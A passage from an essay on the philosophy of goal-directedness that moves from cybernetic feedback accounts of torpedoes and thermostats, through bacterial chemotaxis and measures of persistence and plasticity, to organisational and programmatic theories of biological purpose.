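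| Purposeful, without feedback | No signals from the goal once the movement has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | Follows the goal's present position | An amoeba following a source |
| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | Anticipates the goal's future position | A cat running to where a mouse will be |

They defined a goal as a final state in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to have no purpose, and a gun can serve a purpose but can also be fired at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because of how it works. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

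They described such behaviour as controlled by the object's margin of error with reference to a goal. This description uses the word *goal*, so it can't explain what a goal is. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) offered a version without the word, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. This version isn't circular, but it also applies to the foxes.

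Feedback can also fail. Suppose a torpedo checks its heading once a second and turns by g times the angle by which it is off target. If we ignore how far the torpedo and the ship move in that second, each turn changes an error of e to (1 − g)e. With g = 0.5, an error of 8° shrinks to 4°, 2° and 1°. With g = 2.5, the same error becomes −12°, then 18°, then −27°, so the torpedo swings more and more widely and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, move in a very similar way. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

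The patient is surely trying to drink, although the movement is neither persistent nor plastic with respect to drinking. Feedback handles this case better than the soft conditions do. The swinging torpedo never settles on the ship, but we can identify its target as the heading at which it would make no correction. To find that heading, however, we have to know how the torpedo responds to errors, which we may not learn from one failed run.

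### The exchange of 1950

Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected emphatically to almost everything in the paper, as Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. *Philosophy of Science* printed his objections, their reply and his rejoinder together in its October 1950 issue.

Some of the problems were easy to fix, such as Taylor's remark that on their definition a motionless object is "behaving" if the things around it move. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) recounts two more serious objections. Under the definition, a roulette wheel would become purposeful if someone added a weight to it, because it would then always come to rest in the same position, which is a final condition of the required sort. A clock would become purposeful if it happened to break down at midnight on 1 January, because it would then reach a definite correlation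 in time with an event.

The 1943 paper could have supplied an answer, since it had suggested that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, and neither the wheel nor the clock receives signals from its supposed goal. But in the wheel's case, according to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener instead revised their classification to include *passive* purposeful behaviour, with the weighted roulette wheel and the compass as examples. A compass needle swings back to north after a nudge much as the marble rolls back to the bottom. They therefore accepted as purposeful the kind of system that Nagel later tried to exclude, but they still used feedback to define the narrower class they called teleological.

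Nahas reports that they also insisted we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without studying or speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a person.

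It may make no difference for predicting where the car will go in the next few seconds. But a single act often can't even show whether a system uses feedback. A torpedo that runs in a straight line and one that homes in on its target may follow the same path to a stationary ship, but only the homing torpedo would have changed course if the ship had moved. Similarly, Taylor's clock stopped at midnight, but nothing in it would have compensated if something had made it stop earlier. A behavioural definition therefore has to cover what a system would do as well as what it does.

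### What the system would do

In warm weather a thermostat may do nothing for weeks. It can still have the goal of keeping the room from falling below 20 °C, because the heater would come on if the room cooled. Under the counterfactual form of the soft definition, any system is directed towards a goal state if and only if it would correct itself when disturbed. The example of the dog in the cave showed why this definition was needed, but the cold air outside the cave was already a problem for the definition.

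Tugby argues that the problem is systematic. Philosophers have tried to define dispositions in the same way, for example by saying that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. These definitions face three kinds of counterexample, and each kind also arises for goals.

The first comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who objected to the view that a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. He imagined a machine, an "electro-fink", that switches off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, yet no current would flow on contact. Similarly, someone could fit the house with a device that cuts the sensor wire as soon as the temperature starts to drop. Until then the thermostat is in perfect order, but it would not correct a disturbance. Tugby's own example is a cat that is waiting for a mouse,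 but whose owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared.

David Lewis repaired the definition of dispositions by supposing that the thing keeps the internal property responsible for the disposition long enough to produce the effect. In the house, this means considering only cases in which the wire stays intact. But this does not rule out what philosophers call antidotes, which block the effect from outside. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to start a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent it without changing the uranium's own properties. In the house, a device that opens every window whenever the heater comes on would keep the room cold even though the thermostat, wire and heater all work.

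Other additions make an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. In an example from Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if anyone struck it, a man who hates the sound of styrofoam would hear it and come to tear the dish apart. Suppose likewise that the house has no thermostat, but a neighbour watches a thermometer through the window and comes in to light the stove when necessary. The room would return to 20 °C after a disturbance, although nothing in the house is directed towards that temperature.

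A defender of the counterfactual definition can say that the last case depends on where we draw the boundary. The house *and the neighbour* form a system directed towards 20 °C, which seems right. The window-opener is harder to handle this way. The natural reply is that the window-opener takes the thermostat beyond its limits, as an outside temperature of −25 °C does, but the definition then has to specify those limits. No one could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the correction, the definition becomes trivial, because it requires only that the system correct itself when nothing prevents it from doing so.

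Tugby considers promising a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that a thing has a disposition if it would show the effect in a suitable proportion of cases. This proposal too faces a charge of triviality. A thermostat corrects for most of what happens in an ordinary house, and window-openers are rare. The proposal might satisfy a biologist who wants to measure degrees of persistence, but someone still has to choose the cases and the proportion.

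Tugby's alternative is to reverse the order of explanation. Some philosophers think that dispositions are real properties, or *powers*, that can't be reduced to facts about what would happen. A power is directed towards a particular effect whether or not the effect ever occurs. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is a power of this kind that belongs to complex systems. Different starting conditions can activate it, and it can produce its effect despite obstacles. On this view, the thermostat's goal-directedness explains why it would correct a fall in temperature, rather than the other way round. Added devices can therefore block or fake the correction without affecting whether a system has the goal.

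Powers theorists disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it with the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Others regard it as a relation between properties, and still others as a basic state of being directed at an end. The view also leaves open how much flexibility goal-directedness requires. Tugby acknowledges that if only a little is required, most or even all powers may turn out to be goal-directed. He also notes that the view may have trouble with goals that are impossible to achieve.

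A thermostat is a hard case for the claim that the power is irreducible, because an electrician can explain everything it does in terms of the strip, the switch and the wire. Tugby allows that the powers of the parts may ground the power of the whole, but argues that grounding is not reduction. It is still not obvious how the power view identifies the goal. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that aims to kill but only ever wounds its prey. Both what the bird does and what it would do in other circumstances suggest that its goal is to wound. If it nevertheless has a power directed at killing, something must direct that power at killing rather than wounding. In an animal, this might be a desire. A torpedo has no desires. If a faulty sensor always takes it ten metres behind the ship, the obvious reason to say it was meant to hit the ship is that somebody intended it to.

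### Goals from outside

A thermostat meets part of the hard definition. Its strip, dial and wiring exist before the room warms up and determine where the warming stops, so in a broad sense they are an internal program. But the program does not maintain the thermostat, which eventually wears out and has to be replaced, and it does not make more thermostats. The torpedo is even further from maintaining itself because it explodes when it reaches its goal, and unlike a salmon that dies after spawning, it leaves no offspring.

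Principia Cybernetica Web calls machines like these *allopoietic*, meaning that they serve to produce something other than themselves. It also holds that their designers build their primary goals into them, whereas natural selection has built survival into living things. In the older terms that Nahas traces to Aristotle and Kant, the machines' goals are extrinsic and an organism's are intrinsic. (Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but they meant only that seeking a target is part of how it works.)

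The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that the cybernetic account confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. A torpedo serves a navy's purposes but, in Jonas's view, has none of its own. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson made a similar distinction in his 2013 paper *Organisms ≠ Machines*. As *A Matter of Time* reports, he argued that a designer or user assigns the function of a hammer, a thermostat or an engine, while an organism's parts maintain the system that keeps them working. *A Matter of Time* puts the distinction in terms of norms, the standards by which a state counts as better or worse for a system. A thermostat and a cell can both hold a steady state, but their norms have different origins.

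Nahas also argues that extrinsic purposes can't be the only kind, because they depend on something else that has purposes of its own. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to explain organisms by analogy with thermostats. But it doesn't follow that the thermostat has no goal, because a machine can have a goal that came from its maker.

The main reply to Jonas and Nicholson is that where a goal came from does not settle whether a system has it now. Tugby gives two arguments for this on behalf of Nagel's side. First, a system with the right organisation could come about by accident, and it would arguably be goal-directed although nobody designed it. Second, a designer's intentions don't guarantee the system's goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that someone could build a weapon that was organised to kill innocent people, contrary to the builder's intentions. Similarly,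 if a torpedo that follows engine noise turns round and chases the submarine that fired it, the crew's intention to hit another target doesn't show that their submarine isn't its goal.

Origins are probably not the main issue for the other side either. Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked that "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", whether another cat gave birth to it or a laboratory synthesised it. A synthetic cat would have makers, but it would hunt and keep warm on its own behalf like any other cat. Bogdan could agree, since he allows for goal-directed systems that are not biological. His definition excludes the thermostat because of what its program does, and would exclude it even if thermostats occurred naturally. *A Matter of Time* treats the source of a system's ends as one diagnostic among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

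So the dispute is over whether a goal has to belong to something that maintains itself. The goal need not benefit the system that pursues it. A guide dog heading for a shop door is goal-directed, even if only its owner wants anything from the shop. Bogdan's condition applies to the whole dog, which does maintain itself, and perhaps the dog could only be trained because it already had goals such as food and company. The torpedo doesn't maintain itself, and it had no earlier goals for its makers to build on. But it responds to a ship's movements just as the dog responds to obstacles on the pavement, and someone who wants to predict or prevent its arrival needs to know its target.

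People's purposes are harder to leave out of the explanation when a machine goes wrong. Suppose the metal strip ages and now closes the switch at 17 °C. The house is as persistent and plastic as before, but now with respect to 17 °C. The occupants are right to call the thermostat faulty, but only because they wanted 20 °C. Nothing about 17 °C is bad for the thermostat. When the mammal's blood stays at 85% water, by contrast, this is a failure because of the animal's own survival, whatever anyone wants from it. A follower of Nagel can still say that the house's goal is now to stay at 17 °C, but has to refer to what the occupants want to explain why this is a fault.

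## A bacterium swimming towards food: a system that meets both definitions

A bacterium that swims towards food corrects its course by feedback, as a homing torpedo does. Unlike a torpedo, it also feeds, repairs and copies itself. It therefore arguably meets both the soft and the hard definition, but its goal is different under each.

### Running and tumbling

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight *run*. When a motor switches to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles*, which points it in a new and largely random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that an average run lasts about a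 second and an average tumble about a tenth of a second.

The cell can't steer, so it moves towards food by changing when it tumbles. A tumble becomes less likely while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it. Biologists call this *chemotaxis*.

Even a small difference in run length is enough to carry a cell up the gradient. Suppose it moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.1 seconds when it is heading up the gradient and 1 second when it is heading down. One run in each direction takes it 22 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 2 micrometres. With two tumbles of 0.1 seconds each, this takes 2.3 seconds, so the cell climbs at about 0.9 micrometres per second and advances a millimetre in about 19 minutes.

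To detect a rise, the cell compares the concentration over roughly the last second with the concentration over the three seconds or so before that. A much longer comparison would help little, because water molecules constantly knock the cell off course. If it swam for about ten seconds without tumbling, its direction would typically change by about 90°.

The comparison depends on two processes that run at different speeds. Receptors on the cell's surface control a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. This kinase attaches them to a messenger protein that makes the motors turn clockwise. When an attractant binds to the receptors, the kinase becomes less active, and the cell tumbles less often within a fraction of a second. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which makes the kinase more active again. After some seconds, or minutes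 if the change was large, the cell tumbles as often as before, even though the attractant is still there. This is *adaptation*. The methyl groups act as a record of the recent concentration, and the receptors respond to changes from that level.

Also in 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria respond to changes in concentration over time, not to differences in space. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with more attractant. The concentration was the same everywhere, but for a while the cells swam smoothly and hardly tumbled, as if they were climbing a gradient. This error is similar to a thermostat switching off the heating in a cold room because a candle is burning under it.

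### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two soft conditions into numbers. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves the system makes, G is the number of moves that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a randomly moving object would make such a move. A system that always moves closer scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

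The correction for chance matters because surroundings alone can make a system look persistent. A bacterium at the edge of a dish with food in the middle will tend to move towards the food whether or not the food attracts it, because it can't go further out. In open water, where half of all random moves along a line are good, R is 0.5 and the formula becomes 2G/N − 1.

They define plasticity as

Q = 1/S

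where S is the slope of the line that best fits a graph of path length against starting distance. If a system heads straight for its goal, each extra centimetre of distance adds a centimetre to its path, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra centimetre adds two centimetres, Q is 0.5.

This differs slightly from Nagel's plasticity, which requires only that a system can reach the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea point out that a random walk along a line or across a flat surface will eventually reach any given place if nothing repels it. Aimless wandering would therefore count as plastic under Nagel's condition alone, so they measure how directly a system reaches the goal.

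Lee and McShea's data on *E. coli* came from Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik at the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The cells swam in a narrow channel between two reservoirs, only one of which contained the attractant methylaspartate. Lee and McShea recorded each cell's position along the channel every half-second and divided the channel into bands because the attractant's concentration varied along it.

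In one band near the middle, the cells made 26,303 moves, of which 13,748, a share of 0.5227, were towards the higher concentration. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance and dividing by 0.5 gives a persistence of 0.045. Most of the other bands scored about 0.04. If a cell is running nearly all the time, a score of 0.04 means its runs up the gradient last only about 8% longer than its runs down.

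The bias is tiny but almost certainly real. In 26,303 coin tosses, the share of heads would typically differ from a half by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points here. Successive half-seconds of the same run are not independent, as coin tosses are, but the score for this band was positive on all three days of the experiment.

For comparison, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. The person always started in the centre, and the experimenters moved the source between the 40 runs. When the finger was between three and four grid units from the source, 85 of its 120 moves brought it closer, a share of 0.708. A random move would have done so with a probability of 0.442, partly because only one of the four possible moves brings a finger closer when it is directly in line with the source. Persistence was therefore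 (0.708 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442), or about 0.48.

| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Higher concentration of methylaspartate | Hidden heat source |
| Persistence | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.09 to 0.48 at distances of up to 12 units |
| Slope S | 1.40 and 1.99, for two different finishing lines | 5.67 |
| Plasticity | 0.71 and 0.50 | 0.18 |

The table does not show that bacteria are more plastic than people, and Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two because the tasks were so different. The calculations also differ in ways that favour the bacteria. The plasticity calculation for bacteria included only cells that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them. This may have left out the most roundabout paths, although Lee and McShea see no reason to expect a systematic bias. For the person, they measured starting distance in a straight line but path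 length in steps along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would score below 1 when the source lay diagonally from the centre.

### What the scores measure

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, much as there may be several kinds of intelligence. The bacteria showed low persistence and high plasticity, while the person showed high persistence and low plasticity.

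Their evidence for independence relies on the comparison they advise against. Their thought experiment is more convincing. One person zigzags towards a goal, getting slightly closer with almost every step but walking a very long way. This person is persistent but not very plastic. Another mostly shuffles about in tiny random steps but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal, which makes them plastic but not very persistent.

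It is less clear that the scores show that goal-directedness itself comes in degrees. The person's persistence was highest within about four units of the source, where they could feel the heat. It was lower further away, and would probably have been close to zero without the visible edges of the plate to help guide the search. But the person was trying to find the source all along. They just had less information when they were further away, so the score measures success in tracking a goal, which can vary while the goal stays the same.

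The scores also don't determine which systems are goal-directed. Lee and McShea say this explicitly and decline to set a minimum score. A minimum would give odd results, because the marble in a bowl of syrup always moves towards the bottom by the shortest path, so it would score 1 on both measures, well above the bacteria.

The measures don't identify the goal either; somebody has to specify it before counting good moves. For the plasticity scores, Lee and McShea chose two finishing lines across the channel more or less arbitrarily. The cells had no reason to stop at either line, and the two lines gave quite different scores. This is acceptable when measuring goal-directedness, but a definition based on behaviour needs the behaviour to determine what the goal is.

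### A field outside the cell

McShea also has a theory of what makes persistence and plasticity possible. As Lee and McShea summarise it, a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger *field* that directs it, such as the chemical gradient around the bacterium or the shape of the wall for someone feeling for a light switch in the dark. When the entity strays, it is still inside the field, which can redirect it. Because the field covers a wide area, the entity can also find its way from many starting points. McShea offers this as a structure that most goal-directed systems share, not as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

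The theory fits chemotaxis well. Nothing inside the cell represents where the food is, and each tumble points it in a random direction. In a uniform solution, the same cell, with the same motors and receptors, wanders in no particular direction. Explaining how it climbs a food gradient therefore requires the gradient as well as the cell's internal program.

But the gradient isn't enough on its own. A cell without working receptors wanders in a gradient just as a normal cell does in a uniform solution, and Macnab and Koshland's bacteria show that cells can behave as if they were climbing a gradient when there is none. A field alone doesn't distinguish the bacterium from the marble either, since the slope of the bowl also surrounds the marble and redirects it from wherever it is. The difference is that the slope pushes the marble, whereas the attractant only affects when the cell tumbles, and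 the cell supplies the energy for swimming.

### A cell that makes its own parts

The hard definition requires an internal program by which a system maintains and replicates itself. *E. coli* maintains itself by taking in nutrients and replacing damaged parts, and it replicates by dividing, about every 20 minutes under ideal conditions. Its genes for receptors, kinase and motors exist before any particular swim. It is harder to say whether genes amount to a program, especially for embryos. But some philosophers argue, without mentioning programs, that a cell has a goal because of the way its parts depend on one another.

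Organisational accounts start from the idea of a *constraint*. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) defines a constraint as a material structure that makes a process possible by limiting its outcomes, and that is unaffected by the process while it takes place. A pipe constrains the flow of water. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction, because it speeds up the reaction without being used up. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) specifies that constraints are conserved at the time scales relevant to the process. Over longer periods, pipes rust and enzymes break down.

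A cell replaces its own enzymes, unlike a pipe, which a plumber has to replace. An organisation has *closure of constraints* when each of its constraints depends for its existence on another constraint within it, which also depends on the first, directly or through other constraints.

One such loop in *E. coli* has three parts:

1. The cell membrane stops the contents of the cell from drifting away. It consists largely of fatty molecules, which certain enzymes help to make.
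2. Those enzymes are proteins, which the cell's ribosomes assemble from amino acids. A ribosome adds some 15 to 20 amino acids per second, so an enzyme of 300 takes it less than half a minute.
3. The ribosomes can only work, and the cell can only build new ones, because the membrane keeps the ingredients together.

Each part is stable during the process it controls, and each exists because of the others. The flagella belong to a longer loop, since they carry the cell to nutrients, which the ribosomes use to make new parts, including flagella. A flame also helps keep itself going, but it has no set of parts that produce one another.

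Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, argue that closure gives a system goals. An explanation is teleological if it explains why something exists by what it does. In most of nature, such explanations are false. Rivers carry water to the sea, but they don't exist because they do so. In a cell, however, the effects of the parts' activity help to bring about the conditions on which the cell and its parts depend. The cell exists now partly because of what it did a minute ago. They conclude that the cell's activity has an end, which is the cell's own existence.

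The cell's earlier activity maintains the later cell, so no future event causes anything here. For Mossio and Bich, a system has a goal of its own only if it produces constraints on itself. The water cycle is also a causal circle, since water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and returns to the sea, but it does not meet this condition because it does not build the structures that channel it.

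In 1790 Kant described organisms as wholes whose parts produce one another. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, however, he treated their purposes as a guide for research and not as something science could find in nature. Mossio and Bich claim that science can find them. Their claim also differs from the common view that natural selection gives organisms their goals. On that view, a trait exists because of what it did for an organism's ancestors, whereas in Mossio and Bich's account the circle is complete within the life of a single cell.

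### Having a goal and pursuing it

Ten years after the argument first appeared online, Bich criticised it for relying on closure alone. Closure may be too broad a criterion, because some ecosystems may have it, yet people would hesitate to say that a forest pursues goals. It is also unclear whether closure exists in whirlpools, or in the regular patterns of rising and sinking water that form in a thin layer heated from below. On some interpretations, these patterns constrain the motion of the water that makes them up.

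The more serious problem is that closure leaves out most of what cells do to stay alive. A network whose parts each did one thing whenever they could would soon fail. *E. coli* does not make all its proteins all the time, which would waste scarce material. On the original account, a system either maintains itself or doesn't, so the account can't describe how a system maintains itself in different ways as circumstances change.

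Bich therefore adds *regulatory control*. Besides the constraints that produce and repair its parts, a cell has constraints that act on other constraints. These regulatory constraints respond to conditions inside or outside the cell and change what the other constraints do in ways that help to maintain the cell as a whole. Bich's example is a kinase that switches metabolic enzymes on or off when a signal is present. The kinase in chemotaxis also fits the description because it responds to the receptors and acts on the motors. According to Bich, a system with closure has a goal, and it actively pursues that goal if it also regulates itself.

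The new condition excludes whirlpools, which have at most one constraint and nothing to regulate it with. Bich also thinks the condition allows for mistakes, because a system that can respond in several ways can respond in the wrong way. Ecosystems probably fail the condition, although Bich leaves open whether some could meet it.

The revision brings the hard side closer to the soft one, because a regulated system adjusts its behaviour to its circumstances, and an observer sees that adjustment as persistence and plasticity. Such behaviour doesn't require regulation, though, since the marble recovers from disturbances without any internal regulation. Unlike Bogdan's definition, Bich's account grounds goals in self-maintenance and doesn't require the system to copy itself.

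In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda objects that many goals have little to do with survival on any given occasion. An animal trying to eat an insect won't die if this particular insect escapes, and an *E. coli* cell that misses a patch of sugar may live for days. Regulation partly answers this objection, because it lets Bich say that the cell swims to maintain itself even when it could survive without the sugar. But to say that *sugar* was the goal of that swim, we need something more specific than the cell's existence.

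### Attractants that bacteria cannot use

In Lee and McShea's data, the bacteria that scored 0.04 for persistence were swimming towards methylaspartate, which they can't metabolise and so can't use as food. Methylaspartate resembles aspartate, an amino acid that *E. coli* can use, closely enough to bind to the same receptor.

*E. coli*'s response to other chemicals also depends on whether they bind to its receptors, not on whether it can feed on them. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it. He also found that some chemicals *E. coli* readily uses do not attract it.

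Under the soft definition, the cells' goal in the channel is a higher concentration of methylaspartate, because they swim towards it from different starting points and after random deflections. Under the hard definition, their goal is to maintain and replicate themselves, and swimming towards methylaspartate is a means to that goal that doesn't work in this case. In the terms of Hill and colleagues, methylaspartate carries the marker of a nutrient without being one, as an angler's fly carries the markers of an insect.

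This gap also exists outside the laboratory. Larry Wright's plankton track constant light but benefit from something else. Constant light is their goal under the soft definition, but only a means to survival under the hard one. A bacterium in a sugar gradient reaches something it can eat, whereas the plankton use the light only to find the right depth.

The soft definition seems closer to what a biologist wants to know about a particular movement. "To stay in existence" is the goal of every cell at every moment, so it does not distinguish swimming from dividing or repairing DNA. But behaviour alone does not single out one goal either. Adaptation returns the kinase to its usual level of activity after the concentration rises or falls, across a wide range of concentrations. The kinase's activity is therefore persistent and plastic, which makes its usual level another goal state by the soft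 conditions. A follower of Nagel could accept that the cell has both goals, but would still have to explain why we regard swimming towards food as what the cell is doing and keeping the kinase's activity steady as part of how it does it.

A defender of the hard definition can reply that the kinase helps the cell reach nutrients, which maintain it. But methylaspartate makes this reply awkward for Mossio and Bich, who look only at the present organisation. Suppose a cell grows up in a medium that supplies all its food evenly, and the only gradient it ever meets is one of methylaspartate. Its chemotaxis has never helped to maintain it. We could say that swimming up gradients would help the cell in more normal surroundings, but then we are relying on what the system would do, as the soft definition does. Saying that it helped the cell's ancestors would mean relying on natural selection instead.

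### Whether calling a cell an agent explains anything

Biologists and philosophers have recently debated a stronger claim, that organisms are *agents* and that their agency explains things that mechanisms do not. For Fulda, an agent is a goal-directed system whose goals are its own. Agency in this sense does not require a mind, so a bacterium counts as an agent. A guided missile is not one, because its goals come from its designers.

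Fulda considers a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient. A mechanical explanation traces the swim from receptor to motor and explains why it happened, but in that explanation, it is incidental that the cell reached food. Fulda thinks we also need to explain why the cell did this *rather than something else*, and the answer is that reaching glucose required it in the circumstances. The cell would have swum elsewhere if the glucose had been elsewhere, and it would have used a different part of its repertoire if its goal had been different. The goal also gives us a standard for judging whether a response is appropriate.

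Fulda answers the worry that this brings in something unscientific with an analogy to viscosity. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, yet they all resist flowing, and physicists can explain how they flow without following each molecule. Viscosity always has some molecular basis, but that basis doesn't define it, whereas gold is defined by the structure of its atoms. Fulda argues that we should define agency, like viscosity, by a pattern of behaviour, and then use closure of constraints to explain how living things produce that pattern.

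If this is right, the soft and hard definitions needn't compete, because only the soft one is a definition. But a missile would also have gone elsewhere if its target had been elsewhere, so the pattern of behaviour doesn't show why its goals are any less its own than the bacterium's. Fulda locates an organism's goals in the way it interacts with its surroundings as a whole, and accepts that there will be borderline cases. But a missile is supposed to be clearly not an agent, and the obvious way to exclude it is to look at what maintains it, which would make closure part of the definition.

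*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, is the most sustained criticism of such views. It argues that the concept of agency is not scientifically useful. Mechanisms explain how bacteria find food, and natural selection explains why they have those mechanisms, since cells that found food left more descendants. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that in organisms without complex nervous systems, goal-directedness is the same thing as adaptation, so agency explains nothing further.

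They also object to finding goals in behaviour. Multicellular organisms reliably die, from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but biologists learn nothing by calling death the organisms' goal. Biologists also can't use a goal to predict when a process will fail. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing it doesn't explain why some wounds fail to heal, though knowing the signals between the cells might.

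Some writers describe it as a decision when *E. coli* runs short of glucose and starts to digest lactose instead. DiFrisco and Gawne describe the switch as a system moving between two stable states when levels of the two sugars change. Heated fluids can also switch between stable patterns, and nobody calls them agents. DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that talk of agency appeals to people because it borrows from psychology, and because people are prone to see intentions even in triangles moving on a screen. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports DiFrisco's worry that the term "agency" will suggest a hidden self-awareness in all living things.

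The science writer Philip Ball replied in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that the target was too broad, though he agreed that anyone who claims that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency has a lot to prove. A more modest defence is that talk of goals is useful. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to work with than a full account of the steps, and can suggest hypotheses about what something is for.

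Chemotaxis is good evidence for the critics' point about prediction. If we knew only that *E. coli* seeks nourishment, we would expect Adler's mutants to ignore the galactose they can't use and methylaspartate to attract no cells. Someone who knows about the receptors would correctly expect both chemicals to attract the cells. Fulda also suggests that if one pathway had failed, the bacterium would have used another. This is true of some things that bacteria do, but *E. coli* has only one kinase of the kind that controls its tumbling, and mutants without it do not climb gradients by other means.

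DiFrisco and Gawne can also explain the mistake. They discuss insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because the shiny surface looks like water. These insects, like bacteria that follow a chemical resembling aspartate, are responding to a cue that used to be reliable. The response's past success explains both why it exists and why it now counts as a failure.

This is a third definition of goal-directedness, by history. It requires neither a present contribution to survival nor a pattern of behaviour, so a cell that has only ever met methylaspartate can still count as goal-directed. But suppose a laboratory assembled a cell from simple chemicals, molecule for molecule like an ordinary *E. coli*. It would swim up a glucose gradient, feed and divide. Nagel and Bogdan could both say that it had goals from its first swim, but on a strictly historical definition it would have none,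 because it had no ancestors that found food.

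## An embryo and a regenerating flatworm: what an internal program explains

The laboratory-made *E. coli* has no ancestors, but it has the same DNA as any other *E. coli*. For the biologist Ernst Mayr, that DNA would have been enough to make its swimming goal-directed. In a 1988 passage reproduced in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger 1993), Mayr wrote that a program could come from natural selection, learning or even one lucky mutation. In his view, whether a process is goal-directed depends on whether a program exists and causes it, regardless of how the program arose.

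Embryos should be the best case for this view, because a fertilised egg reliably becomes an adult without wanting to. But embryos and regenerating animals also make it hard to say where the program is.

### Mayr's programs

Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, calls a process *teleonomic* if it owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. He defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The goal is the endpoint of the process, such as a finished organ, a destination or an act like mating. As in Bogdan's account, the program exists before the process starts, so nothing acts backwards in time. But Mayr does not require the program to maintain and replicate the system.

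In what Mayr calls a *closed* program, the DNA contains all the instructions, as he thinks it does for most instinctive behaviour in insects. An *open* program can also incorporate information that the animal acquires during its life. A gosling, for example, inherits a tendency to follow its parent, but learns from early experience what to follow. Mayr also suggests *somatic* programs, which are in the body and not in the DNA. When a turkey displays to a hen, its nervous system directly controls the display. The nervous system developed under the influence of the turkey's genes but now works independently of them. Similarly, each stage of an embryo is "so to speak" a somatic program for the next.

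He contrasts this with *teleomatic* processes, which have no goals and reach an end simply by following natural laws. For example, a rock dropped into a well stops at the bottom, and a red-hot piece of iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings.

Nagel and the philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that one could equally well call a lump of uranium programmed to decay or a stone programmed to fall. Mayr replied that if so, a stone that falls on a walker in the mountains was programmed to kill someone. This reply is weak, because Engels could say that the stone was programmed only to reach the ground and the walker happened to be in the way. His better reply is that every lump of uranium decays according to the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. For example, a swallow's egg and a frog's egg obey the same physics but reliably develop into different animals.

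Mayr gave negative feedback a minor role. He wrote that the person who sets a thermostat, not the thermostat itself, determines the temperature of a house, and that a naval officer chooses the torpedo's target. Feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more precise, but something else has to set the goal and start the pursuit. Mayr thought the program does both in an organism.

Mayr adopted the word "teleonomic" from the biologist Colin Pittendrigh, who proposed it in 1958, though Hennig notes that Pittendrigh mentioned it only in passing. Pittendrigh wanted biologists to be able to describe things as directed towards ends without treating the ends as causes. Nahas shows that the two men used the word differently. Pittendrigh applied it to anything organised, because he saw organisation as always relative to some end, and he thought an observer could recognise an adaptation without knowing its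 history. Mayr applied it only to processes with a particular kind of cause. He objected to calling a static system teleonomic, because a torpedo in storage isn't pursuing anything. He also worried that treating adaptations as goal-directed would suggest that evolution itself has goals.

So Pittendrigh's term is descriptive, like the soft conditions, while Mayr's is explanatory. (This did not stop both of them from crediting the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues.)

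### Reflexes, clocks and birdsong

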